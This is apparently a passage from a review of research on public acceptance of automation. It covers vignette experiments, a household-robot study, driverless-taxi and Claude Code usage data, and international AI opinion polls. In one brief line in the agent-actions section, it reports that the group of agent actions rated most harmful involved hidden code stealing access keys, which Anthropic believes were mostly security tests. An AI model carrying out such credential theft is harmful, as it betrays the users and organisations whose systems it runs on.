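Klein and colleagues ran two online experiments with 221 people in Germany, one on criticality and one on automation. They kept the system the same within each experiment, so the product did not change along with the criticality. They found no clear effect in either.

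In the test of criticality, respondents imagined that the hiring software mentioned earlier had picked them for either an interview or an immediate contract. Perceived risk did not differ significantly between the two. A randomly chosen person who read about the contract would have about a 44% chance of giving a higher risk score than one who read about the interview, so if anything the contract seemed less risky.

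This isn't surprising, because the experiment raised the importance of the decision without making an error any worse for the person judging it. Respondents took the role of applicants the software selected. For them, a job offer is better than an interview offer, and they could turn down a job they didn't want. A better-qualified applicant whom the software passed over would have something to lose, but no respondent took that role.

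The measure of risk added to the problem because it used a single score to combine how likely and how large people thought the harms and benefits would be. A version with larger possible harms and benefits could leave that score unchanged, even if people saw that version very differently.

The published averages, 48.6 for the contract and 70.2 for the interview, are also doubtful. The gap between them would alone produce more variation in the risk scores than the total reported in the same study's analysis of age and risk. Either the two analyses scored the answers differently or one set of figures is wrong.

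For automation, Klein and colleagues described two other uses of software at work. One was appraising employees' performance, and the other was assigning staff to a sales campaign. In the less automated versions, a manager or company expert checked the software's decisions and could correct them. In the more automated ones, the company adopted the decisions unchecked. Respondents rated their trust in the system:

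| Task | With a human check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Performance appraisal | 4.09 | 4.25 |
| Assigning staff | 4.10 | 3.89 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. For the staffing decision, Klein and colleagues also measured negative emotions such as annoyance and anxiety, which were about as strong with the human check as without it. The researchers had expected the check to matter for appraisal, because an earlier American study by Min Kyung Lee had found that people trust algorithms less than they trust managers with tasks that seem to need human skills. But Lee compared an algorithm with a person, whereas both versions in the German study involved software.

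Germans may still care whether a person checks the software. In the German hospital experiment, with about 3,000 respondents, letting the AI decide lowered support by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Klein and colleagues had only around 110 people in each group, so they would miss an effect of that size about two times in three. Their estimate for assigning staff is almost exactly that large, with people trusting the checked version 0.21 points (0.19 standard deviations) more. The result for appraisal points the other way, but the published wording of that vignette is muddled, because the supposedly fully automatic system makes its decisions "semi-automatically" in one sentence and nobody checks them in the next.

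All the vignettes also described the software as tested, intelligent, reliable and transparent. Klein and colleagues suggest that this reassurance may explain why their results differ from earlier ones. The Aachen delivery game supports them, since danger to people mattered much less in that game when the vehicle had a perfect record. If respondents believe a system rarely makes mistakes, they have little reason to care how serious a mistake would be or who would catch it.

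Klein and colleagues changed criticality and automation in separate experiments, so they could not test whether the effect of one depends on the other. If the British pattern is general, a study that changed only automation would find that people like it if the researchers chose a vacuum, but dislike it if they chose a car.

### A robot that books appointments and carries biscuits

Rahman and colleagues name a 2017 poster by Adeline Chanseau and colleagues as the only earlier work to directly examine how a task's criticality relates to the automation people prefer. Chanseau's group, at the University of Hertfordshire, later studied household robots, first with a questionnaire and then in a furnished house.

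In the questionnaire for *Does the appearance of a robot influence people's perception of task criticality?* (Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018), 84 people rated how critical they considered each chore on a list. Of them, 74% rated booking a blood test as highly critical, and 60% gave that rating to carrying crystal champagne glasses. For vacuuming up confetti, 71% chose a low rating, which supports using a vacuum as the harmless machine in the British and Gulf survey.

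People called a task critical if mistakes could lead to harms such as injury, cost or embarrassment, and uncritical if mistakes were easy to undo. The everyday idea of criticality therefore combines how serious a mistake is with how easily it can be undone. When researchers describe a system as highly critical, some respondents may think its mistakes are permanent.

For the live experiment in *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) invited 50 people to the house to meet a wheeled robot with a tablet and a tray. Each person did four tasks with the robot twice, once with the robot making the decisions and once making the decisions themselves. The robot either chose a date for a blood test or offered a choice of dates. It showed the next step for building a Lego figure when it judged the person ready, or waited for the word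 "next". When they danced together, it made up its own moves or copied the person's. It carried biscuits to the living room by itself, or followed spoken directions such as "left" and "stop".

Afterwards, participants rated how critical each task was, from 1 to 5, and said which version they preferred:

| Task | Median criticality | Preferred the robot to decide | Preferred to decide themselves |
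|---|---|---|---|
| Booking the blood test | 4 | 12% | 84% |
| Carrying biscuits | 4 | 78% | 18% |
| Building a Lego figure | 3 | 20% | 78% |
| Dancing | 2.5 | 26% | 48% |

The two most critical tasks are at opposite extremes of how much control people preferred to keep. Chanseau and colleagues found no significant correlation, for any of the tasks, between how critical a person thought the task was and how much control they preferred to keep of it.

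Participants' comments about the appointment suggest a different reason for wanting control. They wanted to make the final choice, and some felt "infantilised" when the robot made it for them. The robot could correctly find a free date without knowing that the person hoped to keep that day free. Carrying biscuits to the next room involves no such personal choice. Participants felt less in control when the robot did this by itself, but most still preferred it, so they did not want control for its own sake.

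However, the version with spoken directions worked badly. An experimenter in the next room relayed each command to the robot, which caused delays, and the robot sometimes turned left when told to go right because it had found a shorter route. Many participants may have preferred the automatic version because it was faster and smoother. If the robot had obeyed instantly, the share who preferred the automatic version might have been much lower than 78%.

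A doctoral thesis from the same project, *How People’s Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction*, generalizes from these results that people want to give the instructions for mental tasks, however critical, but prefer full automation for critical physical tasks. The experiment had only one task of each kind, so the claim about critical physical tasks is based only on the biscuit task.

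The tasks weren't very critical either. The university's ethics committee did not allow anything that might endanger participants, so the task used biscuits instead of glasses. The worst possible outcome was a broken biscuit, which makes the task more like the British vacuum than the car. With both the vacuum and the biscuit task, people liked not having to steer.

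## What people do with systems already in use

Most people in the surveys and experiments so far judged machines they had never used. Driverless taxis and AI agents are now common enough for researchers to compare people's opinions with their behaviour. People can use both at several levels of automation. An error by a car can kill, while an error by an agent more often wastes time or money. Research on public attitudes seldom compares opinions with behaviour, and the methods that Biały and colleagues list in their review do not include records of use.

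### Partial and full automation on the road

On the car industry's scale, a level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the driver may look away in some conditions but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area, such as one city, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4.

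People's acceptance of fully automated vehicles depends on where they are when the vehicle passes. JD Power (2026), a market research company, surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026. Of the seven kinds of comfort with driverless vehicles it measured, comfort with commercial vehicles carrying goods scored highest, at 46 points. But only 16% of owners were comfortable sharing the road with driverless semi-trucks, and 43% thought them less safe than trucks with human drivers. Both questions could be about the same trucks, but the first makes people think of the delivery and the second of a crash.

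In the South Korean survey, perceived risk predicted lower acceptance of driverless cars, but Park and colleagues measured risk and benefit for AI-based robots in general. Someone who expects little benefit from robots may still want a driverless car so they can sleep on the way to work, so the survey may understate how much benefit matters. Park and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and Sung, in which people who saw more risk in driverless cars thought them less useful and were less inclined to buy one. This finding fits the affect heuristic and the British ratings of the driverless car.

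### Riders and non-riders

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Of all adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

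Even so, the number of rides has grown quickly. Waymo's service was in 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, relayed in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, range from over 1,200 cars around San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles to a few dozen in Denver. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This is a count of rides, not riders, so it could reflect a million and a half people who each rode once or 150,000 who each rode about ten times.

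Riders may trust the cars more because riding changed their minds, or because people who already trusted the cars were more likely to ride. The Pew figures allow a rough check of the second explanation. Out of every 100 adults, 5 have ridden, and 2 of those are very comfortable. About 93 have not ridden, and between 4 and 5 of those are very comfortable. If riding had changed nobody's mind, 30% of very comfortable adults would already have taken a ride, compared with 3% of everyone else. That is hard to believe, because driverless taxis served only some American cities at the time. But people who like the idea may be concentrated in those cities, and the sample contained only about 250 riders, so the 40% of riders who are very comfortable could easily be off by six points or more.

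JD Power's surveys suggest that both explanations are partly right. JD Power (2023) describes riders as "new-tech adopters", who presumably started out more trusting than most. ITS Digest reports that, in the same study, 51% of riders kept an already high level of trust during a ride, 47% gained trust and 2% lost it. Riders reported their own trust, and people can misremember how nervous they were before something went well. The riders had also chosen to ride, and someone who takes a driverless taxi only because no other car is available may be less impressed.

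JD Power (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a driverless taxi were confident about fully automated vehicles, compared with 20% of those who had not. In cities with driverless taxis, 34% of non-riders were confident. Seeing the cars every day may reassure people, but companies may also have started in cities where people were already keen on technology.

None of these surveys measured the same people's opinions before and after a first ride, so they can't separate the two explanations. An even better study would offer free rides to randomly chosen people, including reluctant ones, and compare their later opinions with those of people who got no offer.

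### What accidents do to opinion

Accidents seem to lower acceptance of self-driving cars, though most of the evidence predates today's driverless taxi services. Park and colleagues cite a review by Othman in which public fear of the cars rose and fell with the number of reported accidents. They also cite a drop in average acceptance from 3.6–4.3 out of 5 in 2014, depending on the country, to 3.3 in 2017. Many other things changed over those years, including how much people had heard about the cars.

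A study of Twitter posts, which Park and colleagues also cite, comes closer to showing the effect of a particular accident. After news of the accident, trust fell most among people who had been positive about driverless cars, and they stopped posting favourable comments. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have felt it was the wrong time to praise the technology.

Riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described the opposite process. Their worries faded as rides passed without incident, and hearing no news of accidents gave them a basic level of trust. One participant trusted the cars more in sunny weather because they thought rain could affect the cameras and sensors. This kind of trust depends on what people happen to hear. Hubbard notes that Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although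 its cars drove 18% further. The regulator counts any contact, however slight. Such a drop rarely makes the news, so perceived risk may respond much faster to one bad crash than to steady improvement.

### How much people let an AI agent do

Users of AI agents can change the level of automation themselves, and the company that runs the agent can record what they choose. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it asks for approval before each action, which is step 5 on the ten-step scale of automation. Users can also approve everything in advance, which moves the agent to step 6, where it goes ahead unless they stop it.

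Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions so far) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions so far) | About 9% |

A turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically lasts about 45 seconds. Experienced users give permission less often but step in more often. Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each action to watching the work, and that their trust has grown gradually.

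A change in trust is a reasonable explanation for these numbers, but not the only one. Some users may turn off approvals just because approving dozens of harmless actions is tedious, and others may not have known at first that they could. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach their 750th session, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between riders and non-riders. Users interrupted the agent mainly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

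Users also delegate some kinds of decisions much more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The same user could therefore be near the top of a slider like the Swiss one for execution and near the bottom for planning.

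People who knew more about the task got the agent to do more work per instruction. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in experts' sessions, compared with 5 in novices' sessions. Experts may trust the agent more, or they may write instructions that take longer to carry out.

### Few risky actions, mostly in software

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It had Claude rate each action from 1 to 10 for the harm an error could do, which is close to criticality, and for how independently the agent was working. Some averages for groups of similar actions:

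| What the agent was doing | Possible harm | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending reminders about meetings | 1.7 | 7.6 |

These examples are weak evidence that companies give agents less freedom when more can go wrong. They come from a list of the most harmful groups and a list of the most independent ones, and a selection like that will suggest a trade-off even if the two ratings are unrelated. Across all the groups, Anthropic found few that were high on both. One exception was the most harmful group in the two lists, hidden code to steal access keys, which was rated 6.0 for harm and 8.0 for independence. Anthropic believes that many such cases are security tests.

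Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of about ten actions each. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible and they were spread evenly across sessions, more than a quarter of sessions would include at least one. Irreversible actions are probably not spread evenly, though, and some, such as sending a regrettable email, are not very critical.

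A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, partly because checking every step is impractical when a task has many.

The low level of risk does not show that people refuse to delegate critical work. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can test the result before anyone relies on it. Hospitals and banks may have held back because they fear errors, or because the law or their old computer systems may have limited what they could delegate.

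### Handing over a task or working alongside

Outside coding, most people still chat with Claude. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into those where the user hands over a task and those where the user works with the AI, for example by revising a draft together or asking for an explanation. Users handed over a task in 41% of conversations in January 2025, about 49% in August, and 45% in November, when 52% of conversations were collaborative. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, they handed over the task in about three quarters of uses.

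People left the most decisions to Claude when they asked for apps, websites, games or presentations, and the fewest when they asked for calculations and translations, according to the June report by Anthropic (2026). In the Swiss survey, people gave AI a larger share of more objective tasks. These results are compatible because the survey measured how much of the work people gave to AI, while the report measured how many decisions they left to it. Translation leaves few choices to make, so Claude can do all of the work while deciding very little.

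Delegation also varied by product. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the difference in delegation remained when people were doing the same kinds of task, and a gap also remained when both products used the same model. Some of this could be because people who like to delegate choose Claude Code. But if a product's design can change how much people delegate, their behaviour doesn't directly measure how much they want to delegate.

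Users in richer countries delegated less to Claude and collaborated with it more. According to the June report, this held in earlier data even after adjusting for differences in the tasks people brought. This doesn't show that people in poorer countries are generally keener on automation, because Claude's users there tend to be a small group who use it for technical tasks or coursework.

None of these groups of users is a cross-section of the public. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Even in similar occupations, the share of sessions that women handed over to Claude was 7 percentage points lower than men's. All the figures come from a company that sells the product, and Claude did most of the classifying.

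### Use without approval

A record of use contains no ratings of risk or benefit, so it can't show how a person weighed them, or whether they did. For example, Waymo's weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June 2026 to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and brought them back gradually from the end of July. Hubbard cannot prove that this caused the dip, but it is a more likely explanation than Californians losing trust in driverless cars over the summer and regaining it in September.

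Price could matter as much. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, but losses that large suggest that fares may not cover the cost of the rides. If Waymo had to charge more, some passengers would stop riding even if they thought the cars were no more dangerous than before.

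Some users have little choice, such as employees with deadlines nobody could meet without an AI agent. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers get Waymo's cars through Uber, and some may have just wanted a ride and not cared what was driving. Lack of use is just as ambiguous, since usage figures leave out enthusiasts in cities without driverless taxis. They also leave out pedestrians, who share the street with the cars whether they accept them or not. In JD Power's 2023 survey, only 27% of non-riders were comfortable sharing the street with driverless cars.

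Opinions about hypothetical systems leave out most of what decides use. Pew's respondents had to imagine a driverless car in general, whereas someone deciding whether to take one knows the wait and the fare, and may have a friend who has ridden in one. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in full operation, more than 76% of respondents said that seeing more people use them increased their own trust. People surveyed before any of their friends have tried one cannot easily account for that effect. Opinions can also overstate use, because people can tell a pollster they would ride without having to do it.

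People may also use a system before they are comfortable with it. In the Pew survey, only 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one. Some of the others may have been somewhat comfortable, which is enough for a short trip if the alternative is a long wait.

The worries about AI that people report in polls are often about other people or society, but their decision to use it depends on what it does for them. Among the Claude users in Anthropic's survey, 86% said AI made them faster. Only 10% thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance above 60% for a junior colleague. A senior programmer could hold both views and still use an agent all day, because giving it up would add hours of work and hardly change the junior colleague's prospects.

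In the same survey, people who handed over more of their tasks were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding work. Anthropic found much the same result after adjusting for how long they had used Claude, but could not rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. The pattern seems to reverse across countries, as users in poorer countries handed over more and the survey's respondents there were more worried about job losses.

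## International opinion polls

Usage records cover only people who have tried a product. International polls reach a much broader public, but their questions are usually about AI in general, and their results can seem to contradict each other.

In September 2026, the American polling organisations Pew Research Center and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. In 34 of Pew's 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings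 about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026).

### The main polls

Pew surveyed over 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pew's general question was whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It also asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

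Gallup's survey with Microsoft is the first part of a study that will eventually cover 140 countries. It measures whether people have heard of AI, how often they use it, how they feel about it, what effect they expect it to have and whether they trust it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell explaining that trust here means only trust in AI to provide accurate information.

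The research company Ipsos runs an annual online survey, the AI Monitor. The fifth edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), covers 32 countries. Gillespie and Lockey surveyed 47 countries in a joint study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

| Poll | Countries | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 37 | Fieldwork February to June 2026 | Concern compared with excitement | Medians: 37% more concerned, 41% equally concerned and excited |
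| Pew | 37 | As above | Expected effect on jobs | Medians: 46% fewer, 13% little difference, 9% more, 25% not sure |
| Gallup | 37 | Published September 2026 | Positive and negative feelings | Positive feelings lead in 34 countries |
| Ipsos | 32 | Published June 2026 | Excitement and nervousness | Nearly equal shares excited and nervous |
| Melbourne and KPMG | 47 | Fieldwork November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI | 46% willing |

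A median here is the middle country's figure when the countries are ranked. Each median can come from a different country, so the medians for one question may not add up to 100%.

Press reports of the Gallup survey give conflicting figures for AI use. Gault writes that a median of 43% used it daily. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper, gives an average of 57% who had never used it. These figures add up to 100%, so both can be right only if everyone who has ever used AI uses it daily. The 43% is probably the share who have ever used it.

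### Why Pew found concern and Gallup found good feeling

The different lists of countries may explain part of the gap between Pew's and Gallup's results. Pew surveyed Germany and France, for example, and Diego-Rosell had not yet seen Gallup's results for either. Different lists could easily change a median or a count of countries, but they can't explain why the same country comes out differently in the two surveys.

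In Pew's survey, 50% of Canadians were more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН. In Gallup's survey, Canada ranked near the top for worry, but it was not among the three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones, which were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

Pew's middle answer may account for much of the gap. In a hypothetical country that matches Pew's medians, 37% are more concerned than excited and 41% are equally concerned and excited. If another 16% are more excited, which was the median in an earlier Pew survey, concern leads by 21 points. If the people in the middle had to choose a side, more than three quarters of them would have to choose excitement for it to overtake concern. Such an uneven split seems unlikely among people who said their feelings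 were balanced.

It becomes more plausible when we consider the wording. "Excited" is a stronger word than "concerned". Someone can be hopeful about AI, or like having it, without feeling excited, and can be concerned about something they broadly welcome. YouGov offered a wider choice of words when it asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role over the next decade. Only 7% were excited, but 16% were optimistic, while 22% were cautious and 17% concerned. A question with "excited" as its only positive option will therefore miss many optimists.

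The two organisations also asked about different things. Pew asked about the increased use of AI, which may bring to mind job losses or the end of familiar ways of doing things. Gallup measured people's emotional response to AI itself. Someone who enjoys a chatbot but doesn't want one at the doctor's surgery could answer Pew's question negatively and Gallup's positively.

Gault describes the positive majority once as people who use AI and once as most of the people surveyed, while Chalfant writes of adults in general. The difference matters because people who used AI more often generally felt better about it, so a result for users alone would look more positive than one for the whole population.

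### What happens to the people in the middle

The effect of a middle answer is easier to see within one country. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American adults from 2026. All five recruited people at random, so differences between the results are less likely to come from who took part.

| Survey | Respondents | Date in 2026 | Results |
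|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 | 22–28 June | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 | 4–11 May | 9% positive, with a middle answer available |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 | 19–23 March | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 16 June–19 July | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 2,545 | 9–13 October | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

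Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the ratio varied widely. It was nearly six to one in Pew's survey and 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, where people had to choose between good and harm.

The negative share is almost the same in both surveys, at 52% and 55%, but the positive share is 9% in one and 34% in the other. If the two samples held similar opinions, then of the people who chose Pew's middle answer, nearly all who would take a side in Quinnipiac's survey would take the positive one. The comparison is rough because the surveys were three months apart and expecting good from AI differs from being excited about it. Still, it suggests that the share of people in the middle who lean towards approval may be much higher than the three quarters needed to reverse the result in the imaginary country.

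The 9% are Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI, and the 34% include people who expect some harm but somewhat more good. Saying that only 9% of Americans are positive about AI is therefore misleading, as is saying that a third are enthusiastic.

### Excited and nervous at once

Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited," also combines people with very different attitudes. Someone who is both thrilled and frightened by AI can truthfully choose it, and so can someone who hardly thinks about AI.

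Ipsos measures excitement and nervousness about AI separately, so a person can report both, either or neither. In 2026 the two were nearly equal worldwide, and Ipsos reports that in many cases the same people felt both.

Equal totals alone would not have shown this. Suppose that half the people in two invented countries are excited and half are nervous:

| | Both excited and nervous | Only excited | Only nervous | Neither |
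|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Country B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In country B, half the people support AI and half oppose it. In country A, half have mixed feelings and the other half don't much care. If respondents had to say whether their positive or negative feelings about AI were stronger, both countries could split 50–50, because people in country A might choose almost at random.

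The overlap that Ipsos found puts the real world somewhere between A and B. It also fits the studies in which people rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high, although excitement and nervousness are not the same as ratings of benefit and risk.

### Worry in richer countries

In most of the polls, people in richer countries are more worried about AI. Economics Observatory analysed Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries and found that richer countries were consistently more pessimistic. The United States was among the most sceptical, with other English-speaking countries close behind. The research firm Public First asked people whether AI would make society better or worse, in a poll reported by GZERO Media (2026). The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. In the Ipsos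 survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Gallup found a similar pattern and calls it the "Paradox of the Worried West", because several of the most worried countries also have many daily AI users.

Israel is an exception among rich countries. In Pew's 2026 survey, it was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI, according to TechSpot. АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh, but its figure for Bangladesh is only 10%, so it may have mistaken the share of people who were mainly excited for their lead over those who were mainly concerned.

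How countries rank in their attitudes to AI depends on the question asked, as results from South Korea and Brazil show. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But in 2026, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share of any country. In Brazil, 52% were more concerned than excited, as many as in the United States, yet Brazil was among the four most positive countries when Public First asked about AI's effect on society.

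### What could explain the income pattern

People in poorer countries may expect to gain more from AI. GZERO Media links their optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider access to opportunities. Pew's figures on jobs give this only limited support. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them (27% to 26%). Across all 37 countries, the median share expecting more jobs was 9%. In every country, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than narrow it, even in Pakistan, where the share expecting a narrower gap was highest at 24%. If people in poorer countries expect to benefit, most of them apparently expect benefits other than more jobs or less inequality, such as better health care or schooling.

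Fear of job losses is also lower in poorer countries partly because more people there have no opinion. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the more popular answer. In many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to expect job losses, and TechSpot attributes much of that difference to the fact that others were more often unsure.

Age could contribute to the differences between countries, because poorer countries have younger populations and older adults tend to be more concerned about AI, but the effect is probably small. Suppose that in every country 30% of people under 35 and 45% of everyone else are mainly concerned. If under-35s make up 60% of adults in one country and 35% in another, overall concern will be 36% in the first and 40% in the second. That gap is much smaller than the range in Pew's 2025 survey, from 16% in South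 Korea to about half in the United States. People aged 18 to 34 were also more afraid of job losses than older people in several countries, including Canada, France, India and Indonesia. Younger populations should therefore make poorer countries more worried about jobs, even though those countries are in fact less worried.

Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that people with less education and those who use the internet less were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Both groups are larger in poorer countries, yet concern is less common there. Something about the countries themselves must outweigh these differences between people within them.

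Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) reports that people in richer countries use AI more but may trust it less. It describes a United Nations Development Programme survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, which found that 23.6% of people in countries with high development had used AI for health, education or work in the past month, compared with 14.4% in countries with low or medium development. Greater use alone would also not explain lower trust, because Gallup found that people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it.

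Hearing about AI may have a different effect from using it. Pew researcher Moira Fagan points out that people in wealthier countries have heard or read more about AI, and that people who have heard a lot are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. This fits the overall pattern but not every country. More than half of people in France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 48% in the United States, yet 71% of Americans expected job losses, compared with 60% of people in France. What people hear presumably matters too. Gault notes that company insiders and enthusiasts had spent months telling Americans that AI could end all life on Earth.

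Diego-Rosell suggests that a country's general mood may affect how its people respond. If people are already stressed, that may affect how they answer any question about their feelings, which is plausible for Palestinians during a war. Gallup's data don't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

### Trust in government and democracy

People who trust their government to control AI may fear it less. Ding and colleagues proposed something like this for China, but the international polls have not tested it properly. Pew asked people in seven middle-income countries whether they trusted foreign powers to regulate AI, and found medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. These answers partly reflect what people think of those powers in general. Fagan told reporters that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over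 the past year, which probably raised trust in China on AI. The question also didn't cover people's own governments. Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), did, and found more trust in people's own countries and the EU than in the United States or China.

Party differences in the United States offer a crude test of whether people who trust the government are less concerned about AI. Supporters of the president's party usually trust the federal government more than its opponents do. In June 2026, under a Republican president, 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is small compared with the differences between countries, and about half of the group that probably trusted the government more was still mainly concerned.

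Democracy might also make people less accepting of AI, for example because a free press reports AI's failures and citizens expect to be able to challenge decisions. Most of the worried countries are long-standing democracies, but they are also rich, English-speaking or both, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of democracy from those of wealth and language. Economics Observatory places South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria at the optimistic end, and all four choose their governments in contested elections, so democracy alone doesn't make a public wary of AI. A fair test would compare democracies and autocracies with similar incomes and exposure to AI, and would allow for people in autocracies being less willing to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

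### Who answers the survey

Part of the income pattern may come from the samples. Online surveys reach mainly educated people in cities when much of a country is offline, and Ipsos's samples in several poorer countries are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. Pew found more concern among people with less education and less internet use, so an online sample that misses them will make a poorer country look more enthusiastic than it is.

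The same bias would affect a question about jobs differently. In many middle-income countries, people with more education are more likely to expect job losses, so a sample with too many of them would overstate how common that expectation is. Because the error depends on the question, researchers can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

But sampling can't explain the whole pattern. Pew usually interviews people in poorer countries face to face or by telephone, which reaches people without internet access, and it still finds less worry about AI there.

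Another problem is that many online panels are open to anyone who volunteers. Roser excluded such panels from the American comparison and gives an example of how misleading they can be. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Careless or insincere answers probably matter less for a question about AI, where no answer is outlandish, but they would also be harder to notice.

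### Change over time

Poll results can change from one year to the next because the question or the list of countries changed, rather than people's opinions. Pew's median share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI was 34% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. But the first survey covered 25 countries and the second covered 37, so the median could have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

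The longest useful series covers only the United States, in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. Pew treats the figures as one trend, but Roser notes that the wording has changed. In 2021, the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. These examples are fairly harmless, so the 2021 figures may show less concern than the present wording would have produced.

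Ipsos found a similar pattern with different questions. Attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the launch of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. The evidence for this shift is stronger because two independent series show it at the same time. The later stability is surprising because AI improved greatly in those years. Many people may have formed a view when they first heard of chatbots and kept it.

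Stable overall figures can still hide changes. On the question of whether AI will reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, Pew Research Center (2026) found these shares:

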